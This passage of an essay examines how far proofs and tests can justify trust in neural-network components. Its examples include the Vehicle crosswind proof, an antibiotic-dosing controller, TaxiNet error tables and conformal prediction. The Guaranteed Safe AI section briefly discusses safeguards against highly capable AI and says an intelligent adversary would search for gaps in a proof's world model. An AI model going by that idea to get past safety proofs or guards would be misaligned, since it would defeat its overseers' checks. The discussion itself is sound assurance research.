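Experience with verified software, the kind of evidence Fetzer asked for, now also supports trusting proofs about programs. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked a developer of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, what they still test. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, timing, and whether the specification describes what they intended. Researchers have also found bugs in the verified C compiler CompCert, but in its unverified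 parts. Paulson concludes that bugs don't turn up in verified code.

Paulson doesn't think testing alone is enough. Someone who takes a car for a short drive can predict how it will handle a steep hill. A computer system is more like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew under it.

Fetzer's argument succeeds against anyone who claims certainty about a machine, but the epistemologists who think justification transmits don't claim certainty. For them, Fetzer has pointed out one more premise, that the hardware behaves as its mathematical description predicts, and engineers usually have excellent evidence for it. Smith's objection is harder to deal with because nobody at Thule had thought of a premise about the moon, let alone judged it plausible.

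### Proving a property from the weights

Smith and Fetzer were discussing programs that people had written. If a trained network relies on a model of the world, nobody wrote that model down, so a reviewer can't read it to look for omissions such as the moon. But the engineers have the network's whole formula, including every weight, and people can prove things about formulas.

Take a tiny network that computes

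f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x),

where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone. An engineer wants to know what values f(x) can take when x is between 0 and 1. Testing a million values of x would leave infinitely many untested, but interval arithmetic covers all of them at once:

1. 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
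2. x lies between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x) does as well.
3. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

This gives the range [−1, 1]. The true range is [−0.5, 0], which is a quarter as wide. When x is at most 0.5, the first term is 0, so f(x) = −x, which falls from 0 to −0.5. Above 0.5, f(x) = (2x − 1) − x = x − 1, which rises back to 0.

The calculation gives a wider range than necessary because it treats the two terms as if they could vary separately. For f(x) to equal 1, the first term would have to be 1, which requires x = 1, and the second 0, which requires x = 0. But the bound is still sound. Every step includes all the values that can occur, plus some that can't, so no output can fall outside the final range.

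Whether a loose bound is good enough depends on the specification. The bound of 1 proves that f(x) stays below 2, but it doesn't prove that f(x) is at most 0.25, even though that is also true. A verifier checking the second requirement has to report the result as unknown. It can then split the input range into smaller intervals. On [0, 0.5], [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 1], the same three steps give ranges of [−0.5, 0], [−0.75, 0] and [−0.5, 0.25], so f(x) is never more than 0.25. Verifiers for larger networks use tighter bounds that track how each term depends on x, and they choose the splits automatically.

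The engineer can do this without running tests or knowing what the network is for. Fetzer could accept every step, because f is a mathematical function, but the difficulties begin when someone uses f to steer a vehicle.

### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues did this for a simulated car in *Vehicle*. The paper presents a language, also called Vehicle, for writing specifications of networks. It translates each specification for several other tools, so people don't have to rewrite it by hand for each one and hope the versions match.

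The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a varying crosswind. A sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line, with some error. A small three-layer network takes the current and previous readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways speed. The safety theorem is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

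The proof needs only one fact about the network. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the quantity

output + 2 × current reading − previous reading

must lie between −1.25 and 1.25.

If nothing changed, the car would move sideways as far in the next step as it did in the last one, which would take it to 2 × current position − previous position. The network's output and any shift in the wind are added to that. The proved property keeps the sum of this projected position and the network's output within 1.25 metres of the centre, when the position is calculated from sensor readings. The sensor's errors can add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres, and the wind at most 1. The car therefore ends the step at most 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is half the width of the road, so it stays on the road. Its next sensor reading will again be within 3.25 metres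 of the centre, so the argument can be repeated for as long as the car drives.

Daggitt and colleagues proved this part in Agda, a proof assistant, for any controller with the required property. They then used Marabou, a program for verifying networks, to show that their network has it. Marabou searched for a pair of readings that would take the quantity to 1.25 or more, or to −1.25 or less, and established that none exists.

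The premise about the network comes from its weights, so no one has to drive the car to support it. The premises about the sensor and the wind are hypotheses of the theorem, which no proof supports, and they leave no margin for error. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 metres, the total rises to 3.15 metres and the proof no longer shows that the car stays on the road.

Both premises also contain the word "never". An engineer could test the sensor 3,000 times and conclude that it is rarely wrong by more than 0.25 metres, but the theorem assumes that it never is. To use the test results, someone would have to prove a different theorem, about how often the car leaves the road.

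Daggitt and colleagues call their example a toy scenario. A controller that takes two readings as input is also much easier to specify than the obstacle detector in the braking example, whose task has no formal definition.

### Gaps between the proof and the running network

Even the premise about the network is less certain than it looks, because the network in the proof differs slightly from the one that would run in a car.

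One gap between the proof and the network arises because they are checked with different tools. The largest networks verified entirely inside a proof assistant have a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers can handle millions. The Agda proof therefore includes the car's network as a postulate, which Agda accepts without proof, and depends on Vehicle's report that Marabou found no counterexample. Vehicle does store a digital fingerprint of the network file, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

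The tools also describe the same quantities differently. The network takes numbers between 0 and 1, so a reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. If someone got this conversion wrong, Marabou could correctly verify a property unrelated to the road. Daggitt and colleagues proved that Vehicle translates specifications correctly for training and for Marabou, but they did not prove this for Agda.

Arithmetic is another gap between the proof and the running system. Vehicle models networks as calculating with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. Doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1, so the order of operations can change the result.

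This has caused trouble in practice. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites 2020 work in which Jia and Rinard exploited rounding errors to refute claims that networks were robust, meaning that small changes to an input would not change the result. It also cites a 2025 argument by Szász and colleagues that a verifier can be sound for a network that uses real numbers but not for the network people actually run.

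For a small controller, the engineers could leave a safety margin by proving a limit of 1.24 instead of 1.25 and separately proving that rounding never changes the result by more than 0.01. The rounding proof gets harder as networks grow, because each layer works with the rounded results of the one before. It also requires knowing how the computer does its arithmetic, which can vary between machines.

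The solver may also have bugs, since Marabou is a large program and people generally haven't proved programs like it correct. A partial solution is to have the solver produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. For the tiny network above, the certificate could be the list of three intervals with their bounds. The checker would confirm that the intervals cover everything from 0 to 1 and redo a few subtractions. Finding good intervals may take a long search, but checking them is easy, and a bug in the search can't make a false certificate pass. Other solvers already work with proof assistants this way, and Daggitt and colleagues are trying to adapt the method for Vehicle.

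TorchLean goes further by doing more of the work in Lean, the proof assistant used for the large mathematical proofs described earlier. Engineers normally train a network in one program and then convert it to another format for a verifier, and any such conversion can change what the network computes. George and colleagues instead define the network once in Lean and use that definition to run, train and verify it. The same definition works with exact numbers, 32-bit rounding and intervals. Outside solvers can still do the searching, but Lean checks their certificates against the shared definition.

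This removes a whole class of mistakes. George and colleagues give the example of a certificate for a network with the wrong padding convention, the rule for what to do at the edges of an image. Such a certificate is valid, but for a different computation. But to run networks at a useful speed, TorchLean calls code written for graphics processors, which George and colleagues treat as an unverified interface. They are open about this, so engineers know which parts still need testing. Someone who relies on a TorchLean proof about a network running on a graphics processor is still relying partly on tests of that processor and its code.

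### A verified antibiotic controller

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections, and too much of it damages the kidneys. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose doses from a patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age, weight, and current drug level. They then proved that the drug level never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

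They model the level of the drug at time t after a dose D as

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ describes how fast the body absorbs the drug, kₑ how fast the body eliminates it, and V the volume it spreads through. The level rises, peaks, and then falls. The network has to satisfy one condition: the current level plus the peak from the new dose must not exceed the limit. If doses are far enough apart for each one to peak before the next, the combined level from earlier doses is already falling when a new dose arrives. One can then treat the current level as a fresh start and apply the same condition again, for ever. Marabou verified the condition for the network, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the argument about repeated doses.

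The peak depends on exponentials that Vehicle can't represent exactly, so Sirman and colleagues replaced them with rounded values. Whether to round each one up or down depends on which of kₐ and kₑ is larger. The specification gets the two cases right, but the paper's explanation swaps them. Anyone who checked one against the other would have to notice the mismatch and work out which was correct.

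Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle gives Rocq no certificate, so a translation error or a solver bug could invalidate the whole result. They also ran into a translation problem. To show that a level never exceeds a limit, a solver searches for a case where the level is greater than the limit. Marabou can't handle strict inequalities like this, so the translation replaced them with non-strict ones, which the researchers describe as unsound. They got around this by changing the specification to require every dose to be above zero. Because any dose would be too much at the limit itself, they added a rule that when the level is within 1% of the limit, the network may prescribe only a tiny dose, which they count as zero.

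The paper doesn't evaluate how well the network treats patients, because its aim was only to show that a network could meet the specification. The theorem rules out nothing but overdoses, so a network that gave everyone a uselessly small dose would satisfy it.

A more basic limitation is that the model assumes patients swallow the drug. Hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip, because the gut absorbs very little of it. A drip puts the drug straight into the blood, so the level could peak higher than the formula predicts. Rocq would accept the proof either way. Sirman and colleagues say their model is simplified for a case study, and nobody is proposing to treat patients with it, but this is the kind of gap that Smith described. A pharmacist would spot it immediately, and no improvement to the solver or the arithmetic would fix it.

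### Guaranteed Safe AI

One response to Smith is to include the world in the proof as explicitly as possible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should provide a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

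The crosswind theorem is a small example. Its world model consists of the straight road, the equations for the car's movement, and the limits on wind and sensor error. The model allows for any wind that shifts by at most 1 unit per step, which makes it much easier to defend than a forecast of the wind. Because the limits are explicit, a reviewer who knows the local weather can object if they are wrong.

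Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, objected that this only moves the problem. Developers who couldn't show that their system was safe would instead have to show that their world model was accurate. How serious this is depends on the system. A crosswind is easy to measure, but for an AI system that advises millions of people, the world model would have to cover how people respond to advice, and this could easily be harder to get right than the system itself. Barwise made much the same point about users in 1989.

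Andrew Dickson developed the criticism in a 2024 essay on the limitations of formal verification for AI safety. Dickson argued that proofs about the physical world are proofs about approximations of it. The dangers that worry people most, such as an AI system that helps someone design a virus, involve biology that is too complex to model well enough. Even with a good model, people would have no practical way to measure the starting conditions it requires. Dickson also doubted that AI would improve the models in time to help. Finally, a proof about a machine can't show that a particular physical machine is the one it describes, so somebody has to inspect the machine and keep inspecting it.

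Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, is more optimistic. In 2023, he and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that proof is the only safeguard that will hold against AI systems much more intelligent than people, because even those systems can't do what is mathematically impossible. They also wanted engineers to build things that are easy to verify, such as secure hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. That is a reasonable answer to Dickson's point about inspection, at least for hardware. It is a weaker answer for the virus, because engineers can't choose how the human immune system works.

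The argument about intelligent adversaries gives a reason to doubt proofs as well as a reason to want them. A proof rules out every attack possible within the world model, so a capable attacker would look for places where the model is wrong. Such an attacker would search deliberately for the kind of gap that the moon exposed by accident at Thule.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on this approach directed by Dalrymple. Writing long formal proofs was once a major obstacle, but since Dickson's essay AI agents have become able to do it, as they did for the classification of finite simple groups. That theorem needed no world model, because it is about mathematical objects. Engineers still have to measure a sensor's error to find out whether it ever exceeds 0.25 metres.

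## The view that measured reliability is enough to support a premise

Engineers find out how accurate a distance sensor is by comparing its readings with known distances. They can test a trained network in a similar way, and some philosophers and many verification researchers think that good enough test results can support a premise about the network even if nobody can explain how it works. Most people accept this in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they seem to have had reason to expect it to work.

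### Reliabilism about people and computers

The philosophical version of this view is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in his 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?". Its key idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, is that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. Someone who sees a bird in a tree is justified in believing it is there, even if they know nothing about the retina, because eyesight usually produces true beliefs in such conditions.

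Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), under the name computational reliabilism. Simulations are often epistemically opaque, meaning that a person can't survey all the steps that justify the result. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the account to machine learning. On this account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. A reliable algorithm has a tendency to produce true outputs most of the time, which is more than a good record so far.

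Durán judges whether an algorithm has this tendency by looking for "reliability indicators", which can be checked without tracing how the algorithm arrived at a particular output. Some are technical, such as low error rates and agreement with clinical records. Others concern the science behind the algorithm, the expertise of the people who built it, or whether other researchers have replicated its results.

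### Why testing doesn't require understanding

Reliabilists can defend premise A more easily than most beliefs about computers, because it is a claim about how often the network's outputs are wrong, not one of those outputs. The engineers believe it because they ran tests, so the testing has to be reliable, and it can be even when the network isn't. A network that missed half of all obstacles would be useless in a car, but a few thousand trials would still justify the belief that it misses about half.

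The derivation of the Rule of Three doesn't depend on what is inside the network. It assumes only that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as the encounters in the premise. The same test results would give the same bound for a radar, a human lookout or a trained dog. Someone who thinks the engineers must first understand the network has to explain which step of the derivation fails if they don't.

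Understanding can also mislead people. In the 1980s doctors gave patients recovering from heart attacks drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death in such patients. The explanation was plausible and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in 1989 a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

### The generality problem

Durán doesn't think accuracy alone is enough, and gives the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It classified about 95% correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally learned some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that nobody could be justified in believing that someone is a criminal from the network's output,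 because what counts as criminal depends on laws and social circumstances that the network doesn't represent.

The measurements give another reason for caution. About 730 of the roughly 1,850 photographs showed people whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted. Suppose the network is right 95% of the time about both groups, and someone uses it in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are criminals. It will correctly label 95 of the criminals, but it will also label 495 of the other 9,900 people as criminals. About 84% of the people it labels as criminals will therefore be innocent, even though it is right about 95% of the town.

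So when the network labels someone a criminal and a person accepts the label, the process they use is reliable if described as believing the network, but unreliable if described as believing it when it labels someone a criminal. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Every belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, each with its own reliability, and reliabilists have to say which description counts. According to Kampa's *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Goldman was the first to notice the problem, in the 1979 paper.

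The braking example has the same problem. Suppose only 150 of the 3,000 trials took place at night. The perfect record supports a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 for encounters in general, but for encounters at night the Rule of Three gives an upper bound of 3/150, or 1 in 50. An engineer could reasonably cite either figure for an encounter at night.

The philosopher James Beebe suggested a statistical way to choose. His method keeps dividing the process wherever a division changes its reliability, and uses the broadest class that can't be divided further. Night and day would be separate classes if the network's miss rate differed between them, and wet and dry nights might be too. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson proved in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) that this method either gives no definite answer or continues until each class contains only true beliefs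 or only false ones. In the second case, "reliable" would mean "true", and no false belief could be justified. Kampa proposes a different statistical solution, and mentions that some philosophers now think the problem affects every major theory of justification, so reliabilists may not be worse off than others.

The problem is less serious for a premise in a proof, because the theorem determines which class matters. The braking theorem is about all road encounters, so the engineers need the miss rate across all of them. If 5% of encounters happen at night and the network misses 1 in 60 of those, the night-time misses are only 1 in 1,200 of all encounters, and premise A can still be true. People who drive only at night face the higher miss rate, so they need a different theorem. Durán similarly accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in some settings and not in others, which seems to have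 been the case with IBM's Watson for Oncology when hospitals outside the United States tried it.

Durán's indicators are of limited help in writing such a theorem. A proof needs a premise with a number in it, and Durán leaves open how much weight to give each indicator and what to do when they conflict. Verification researchers have developed several ways to get such a number.

### Why researchers measure vision networks

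Engineers would presumably prefer to prove premise A from the network's weights, like the premise about the car in the crosswind. But they would first have to define which images contain a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, and no formula does this. If they could write one, they could use it as the detector instead of the network.

Researchers can sometimes define a smaller set of images. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) specifies how objects in a scene may move and calculates how much those movements can change each pixel. It then carries those limits through the network and the equations of motion to find every state the vehicle could reach. The method requires a mathematical description of how the scene turns into an image. People can provide one for a simple scene, but not for every effect that fog, glare and dirt on the lens might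 have on a photograph of a street.

### A table of errors for a taxiing aeroplane

Boeing developed an experimental system to steer aeroplanes along airport taxiways. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a photograph taken from the aeroplane to estimate the aeroplane's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) wanted to know how likely the aeroplane was to leave the taxiway, by getting more than 8 metres from the line, or to turn more than 35 degrees away from the line, which would make it difficult to manoeuvre.

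They didn't analyse the network's weights or the camera. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and heading, and counted its errors. To keep the model small, they divided positions into five bands, from far left to far right, and headings into three. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Images |
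|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

Computer scientists call this a confusion matrix and routinely make one when they evaluate a network. Păsăreanu and colleagues used its percentages as probabilities in a model of the aeroplane. For example, whenever the aeroplane in the model points straight ahead, the controller has a 30.4% chance of receiving the estimate "left". The model also contains the controller's rules and a simple description of how the aeroplane moves. A model checker called PRISM then calculated the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of moves.

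The published results are graphs, but the model is simple enough to work through by hand for three moves. The aeroplane starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. Nearly all of its risk of leaving the taxiway comes from one sequence of events:

1. The controller turns right when it should go straight, usually because TaxiNet has estimated a left heading. This has a probability of 26.6% and leaves the aeroplane right of the line, pointing right.
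2. The controller fails to correct the heading, and the aeroplane moves to the far right. The probability is 19.9%.
3. The controller fails to correct it again, with a probability of 17.2%, and the aeroplane leaves the taxiway.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.9%. The risk of turning too far within three moves is about 1.7%. These figures would be alarming for a real aeroplane, but the model is coarse and the system was experimental.

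Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried adding a check on each image. A program had used a separate set of 5,554 images to find combinations of values inside the network that occurred with large errors. One combination of eight conditions occurred in 755 images, and TaxiNet was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees on every one of them. A set of such rules could serve as the check without anyone knowing what the conditions meant. 82.1% of the original images passed, and on those images TaxiNet's accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76%. In the model, the risks over three moves fall to about 0.4% for leaving the taxiway and 0.8% for turning too far.

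The percentages in the table are estimates, and some are based on few images. Only 398 of the 11,108 show the taxiway from the far left. To allow for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT, which takes the counts instead of the percentages and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of the unsafe event. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals were narrower with the check than without it. But FACT is much slower than PRISM, which analysed about thirty moves in less than a tenth of a second. FACT couldn't analyse more than three within two hours.

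To get even that result, they had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never placed a far-left aeroplane to the right of the line, but with 398 images, this error could still have a probability of up to 0.75% by the Rule of Three. In the one smaller case where FACT could include such unobserved errors, the interval hardly changed.

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are representative and that the conditions stay the same. Their model also treats every photograph as an independent draw, which is more doubtful than it looks. When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. If the failures were independent, the probability of this would be 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if the first photograph fails because of fog, the other nine will be foggy too. Steering errors have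 the same problem, because the sequence above requires several in a row, and whatever caused the first may still be in front of the camera.

The generality problem also arises here. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, so a single table covering both may not be accurate for either. Separate tables would be more informative, but each would be based on fewer images. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) avoid filling each cell of a table separately by using a statistical model for a taxiing network in which measurements at one point also inform the estimates for nearby points.

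*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses the same taxiing system without using error rates, by letting the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong. A controller that receives arbitrary estimates can steer off any taxiway, so a proof of safety needs an assumption about which errors the network doesn't make, and that assumption still needs evidence.

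### Monitoring the assumptions

A table made last year can't show whether today's conditions resemble the ones in it. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, therefore continue to collect evidence while the system is running. They first prove that the system is safe under explicit assumptions, for example that it started in a certain region and that its sensor noise is below a certain level. For each assumption, they then build a monitor, a program that uses the latest observations to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. Finally, they combine the estimates into one number.

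The monitors have to be calibrated, meaning that when a monitor gives an estimate of 80%, the assumption should hold about 80% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues adjust each monitor on recorded data to improve its calibration. The simplest way to combine two monitors is to multiply their estimates, so 90% and 80% give 72%. This is correct if the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent.

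If the proof shows that the assumptions together guarantee that the system is safe, then safety is at least as probable as the assumptions all holding. So if the combined monitor's figure doesn't overestimate the probability that the assumptions hold, it doesn't overestimate the probability of safety either. This reasoning is a numerical version of the epistemologists' claim that support for the premises of a valid argument also supports its conclusion, and it holds whether or not anyone understands the network.

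The figure may still be much too low, since a system can be safe when its assumptions are false. This matters because a monitor that raised the alarm every few seconds would be conservative but useless. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the average error, whether too high or too low, is at most the sum of three quantities: the chance that behaviour outside the model is still safe, the chance that behaviour that breaks the assumptions is still safe, and the average calibration error of the combined monitor.

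They tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, each with two monitors. For the car, the multiplied estimates of safety were off by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 29 and 24 for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, they were off by 11 points, compared with 11 and 24. When they sorted the multiplied estimates into ten bands, the worst band overestimated safety by about 18 points in both cases. Squaring the product to make it more cautious removed the overestimate for the underwater vehicle but hardly reduced it for the car.

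Errors of this size are tolerable in a warning that makes the system slow down or call for help, but they are much too large to support a claim like "at most 1 collision in 1,000 encounters". The evidence that the monitors are calibrated also comes from tests, just like the evidence about the network.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose engineers measure a network's error on 19 occasions and use the largest as their limit. They assume that the new error is exchangeable with the others, which means that the 20 errors would be just as likely to occur in any other order. Each of the 20 is then equally likely to be the largest. The new error exceeds the limit only if it is the largest, so the limit holds with a probability of at least 19/20, or 95%.

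In general, the engineers sort N past errors from smallest to largest and choose a probability of failure α that they can accept. The limit is the error in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The probability that the new error is within the limit is at least 1 − α. With N = 19 and α = 0.05, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, the largest error. The argument requires no prior and no theory of how the network works. Its only condition is exchangeability, which fails if conditions change between the measurements and the new case.

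The 95% is an average over both the draw of the 19 past errors and the draw of the new one. If engineers repeated the procedure many times, with 19 fresh measurements and one new case each time, the limit would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions. The limit from one particular set of 19 may hold in more or less than 95% of future cases. Engineers who happened to measure 19 small errors would set the limit too low, and it would stay too low for as long as they used it. For independent measurements of a continuous error, the chance that the limit covers less than 90% of future cases is 0.9¹⁹, or about 1 in 7. With 1,500 measurements, the problem nearly disappears because the true coverage is usually within about one percentage point of 95%.

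The guarantee is also an average over situations. A limit that always held by day and always failed at night would satisfy it if fewer than 5% of cases occurred at night.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use the method in a proof about a simulated car in a valley. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to roll back and forth to gain speed. A network estimates its position from blurred images. Because errors in successive images are related, Geng and colleagues treat a whole run of 90 steps as one observation and record its largest error. The mathematics therefore still holds when fog lasts for an entire run, provided that foggy runs are as common in use as in the data.

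The network is much less accurate in some parts of the valley than in others. A single limit would have to allow for the worst part, so Geng and colleagues divided the valley into regions and calculated a limit for each. The regions share the 5% probability of failure. They used 500 runs to choose the boundaries with a search program, and another 1,500 to calculate the limits. Using the same runs for both would have made the limits look better than they were, because the program would have fitted the boundaries to the errors in those runs.

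The rest of the argument is ordinary proof. Geng and colleagues use a program to calculate, for each step, a set containing every state the car could reach if the network's errors stayed within the limits. The car can leave these sets only if some error exceeds its limit, which happens in at most 5% of runs, so it stays inside them for the whole run with a probability of at least 95%. This probability is again an average over the calibration runs as well as the new one.

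They checked the limits on 2,000 further runs. With seven regions of equal confidence, the limits held in 95.2% of the runs. The sets were about a fifth smaller in total than those from the best version of an earlier method, which uses a different limit for each time step instead of each region. The calculation took 256 hours, compared with 48. In some versions with five or six regions, the limits held in only 94.7% of the test runs, which is compatible with a guarantee that holds on average. In a second case study, they showed that a one-tenth-scale racing car going round a corner stays about 21 centimetres from the walls, again with a probability of at least 95%.

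A 5% chance per run that the proof doesn't apply is a lot for a car that makes several trips a day. Reducing it to 0.1% with a single limit would take at least 999 calibration runs. With exactly 999, the limit would be the largest error in any of them. Splitting the 0.1% equally among seven regions would take at least 6,999 runs for each region.

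## The view that premises must rest on understanding of the network

Tests need about ten times as many trials to establish a failure rate ten times lower. The braking engineers may well need a lower rate than the one in premise A, since a car that met 20 obstacles a day and missed 1 in 1,000 would hit something about every 50 days.

Aircraft regulators set a far stricter standard. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the combined working lives of all aeroplanes of a given type, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at 100 million to a billion flights. The standard works out to at most about one failure per billion flight hours.

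They argue that no feasible amount of testing can establish such a rate. Testers who know nothing about a system except that it has run for n hours without failing can give it only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. The braking engineers' uniform prior leads to the same figure. After 3,000 detections in a row, it gives a probability of 3001/6001, just over one half, that the network will detect the next 3,000 obstacles. Testing an aircraft system for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running day and night.

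Regulators certify airliners anyway, and the safety record suggests that they are right to. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that the testers know something besides the test results. Suppose they are 95% sure that the software contains no critical faults. Software without such faults never fails critically, so before any testing they can be at least 95% sure that it will run for a billion hours without a critical failure. The tests then only have to address the 5% chance that the software does contain critical faults, and n hours without a failure justify expecting about 10n more. Regulators also don't need assurance about the whole fleet's lifetime on the first day. If they start with a few aircraft for a few months and keep adding flying experience to the evidence, 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

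The initial 95% confidence that the system makes no mistakes comes from knowing how it works. It can't come from the tests, because a feasible number of tests is enough only if we already have that confidence. That is why Bloomfield and Rushby require "near-complete understanding of how the given system works and is implemented", as well as of its hazards and how the developers have dealt with them. The people who write flight-control software can say what each part is for, but nobody can do this for a vision network. Nobody starts out 95% sure that a vision network makes no mistakes, either. Everyone expects some, and the engineers run tests to find out how many.

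This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but how much it matters depends on the premise. The 3,000 trials still support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. But without understanding the network, the engineers have no obvious way to support a rate of 1 in a billion with a feasible number of trials.

### Guarding a component that nobody understands

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, updated 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby consider this degree of understanding infeasible for AI components. They recommend trusting such components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler systems, called guards, that can overrule them. Several layers of protection are better than one (defence in depth), and the layers should differ in design so that they are less likely to fail together.

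In the braking example, a guard might be a radar with a short conventional program that stops the car whenever something solid is too close, regardless of the network's output. The engineers could then prove a theorem that replaces premise A with a premise about the radar. The network would still be useful for braking early and gently, but the proof wouldn't depend on it.

A guard also has to identify what is on the road. If its radar can't distinguish a pedestrian from a metal drain cover, it will stop the car for both, and a guard that can distinguish them may need a trained network of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, note that any system that interacts with the world needs an accurate model of it. In an autonomous vehicle, a learned perception system builds that model, and in their view nobody can assure its accuracy. Using two detectors of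 different designs should help, but the evidence that they rarely fail together would again come largely from tests.

They have not softened this position. In a short 2025 paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they complain that attention is shifting from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue that it should shift the other way. On their view, the braking engineers should stop trying to justify premise A and instead redesign the car so that a weaker premise is enough.

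### Elgin's account of understanding

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account to explain what the required understanding consists of. For Elgin, someone who understands a topic has a grasp of it, meaning they can use what they know to explain, predict and act. She compares understanding to a fabric of many commitments that support one another, rather than a single thread running from evidence to conclusion.

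A coherent account also has to be connected to the world. Elgin calls this connection exemplification, and her example is a swatch in a catalogue, which has a certain colour and also stands for that colour. Test results can exemplify a feature too if they actually have it, but trials at noon don't exemplify driving at night. Bloomfield adds that a coherent account with no examples is a delusion, and that examples provide no understanding unless someone has organised them into a coherent account. A bare list of 3,000 successful trials therefore provides no understanding.

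Elgin thinks the account need not be literally true, because understanding depends on "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that reveal what matters by leaving other things out. The braking engineers use one if they treat the car as having a single maximum stopping distance, even though the distance varies with every patch of road.

Formal proof doesn't remove the need for this kind of understanding. Bloomfield writes that even when someone has proved software correct, people still need to know whether its models are valid and apply to the case at hand, and how much to trust the tools. For example, no one could have learned from the proof about the antibiotic controller that hospitals usually give the drug through a drip.

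Bloomfield worries that software that writes assurance documents will make such mistakes harder to catch. People often overestimate how well they understand a complicated system until someone asks them to explain it step by step, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A fluent document can strengthen the illusion. Bloomfield therefore wants each decision maker to write down what they understand and why that is enough. Reviewers might have to find errors planted in a case, or defend the case without help from the software.

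These are sensible proposals, but they concern the people who decide whether to use a system. A regulator could understand the car's risks well, including what the trials covered and what the radar does, without knowing what any of the network's weights compute. Elgin's account supports a demand to understand the car and the evidence about it, but the stronger demand to understand the weights needs a separate argument about what that would add.

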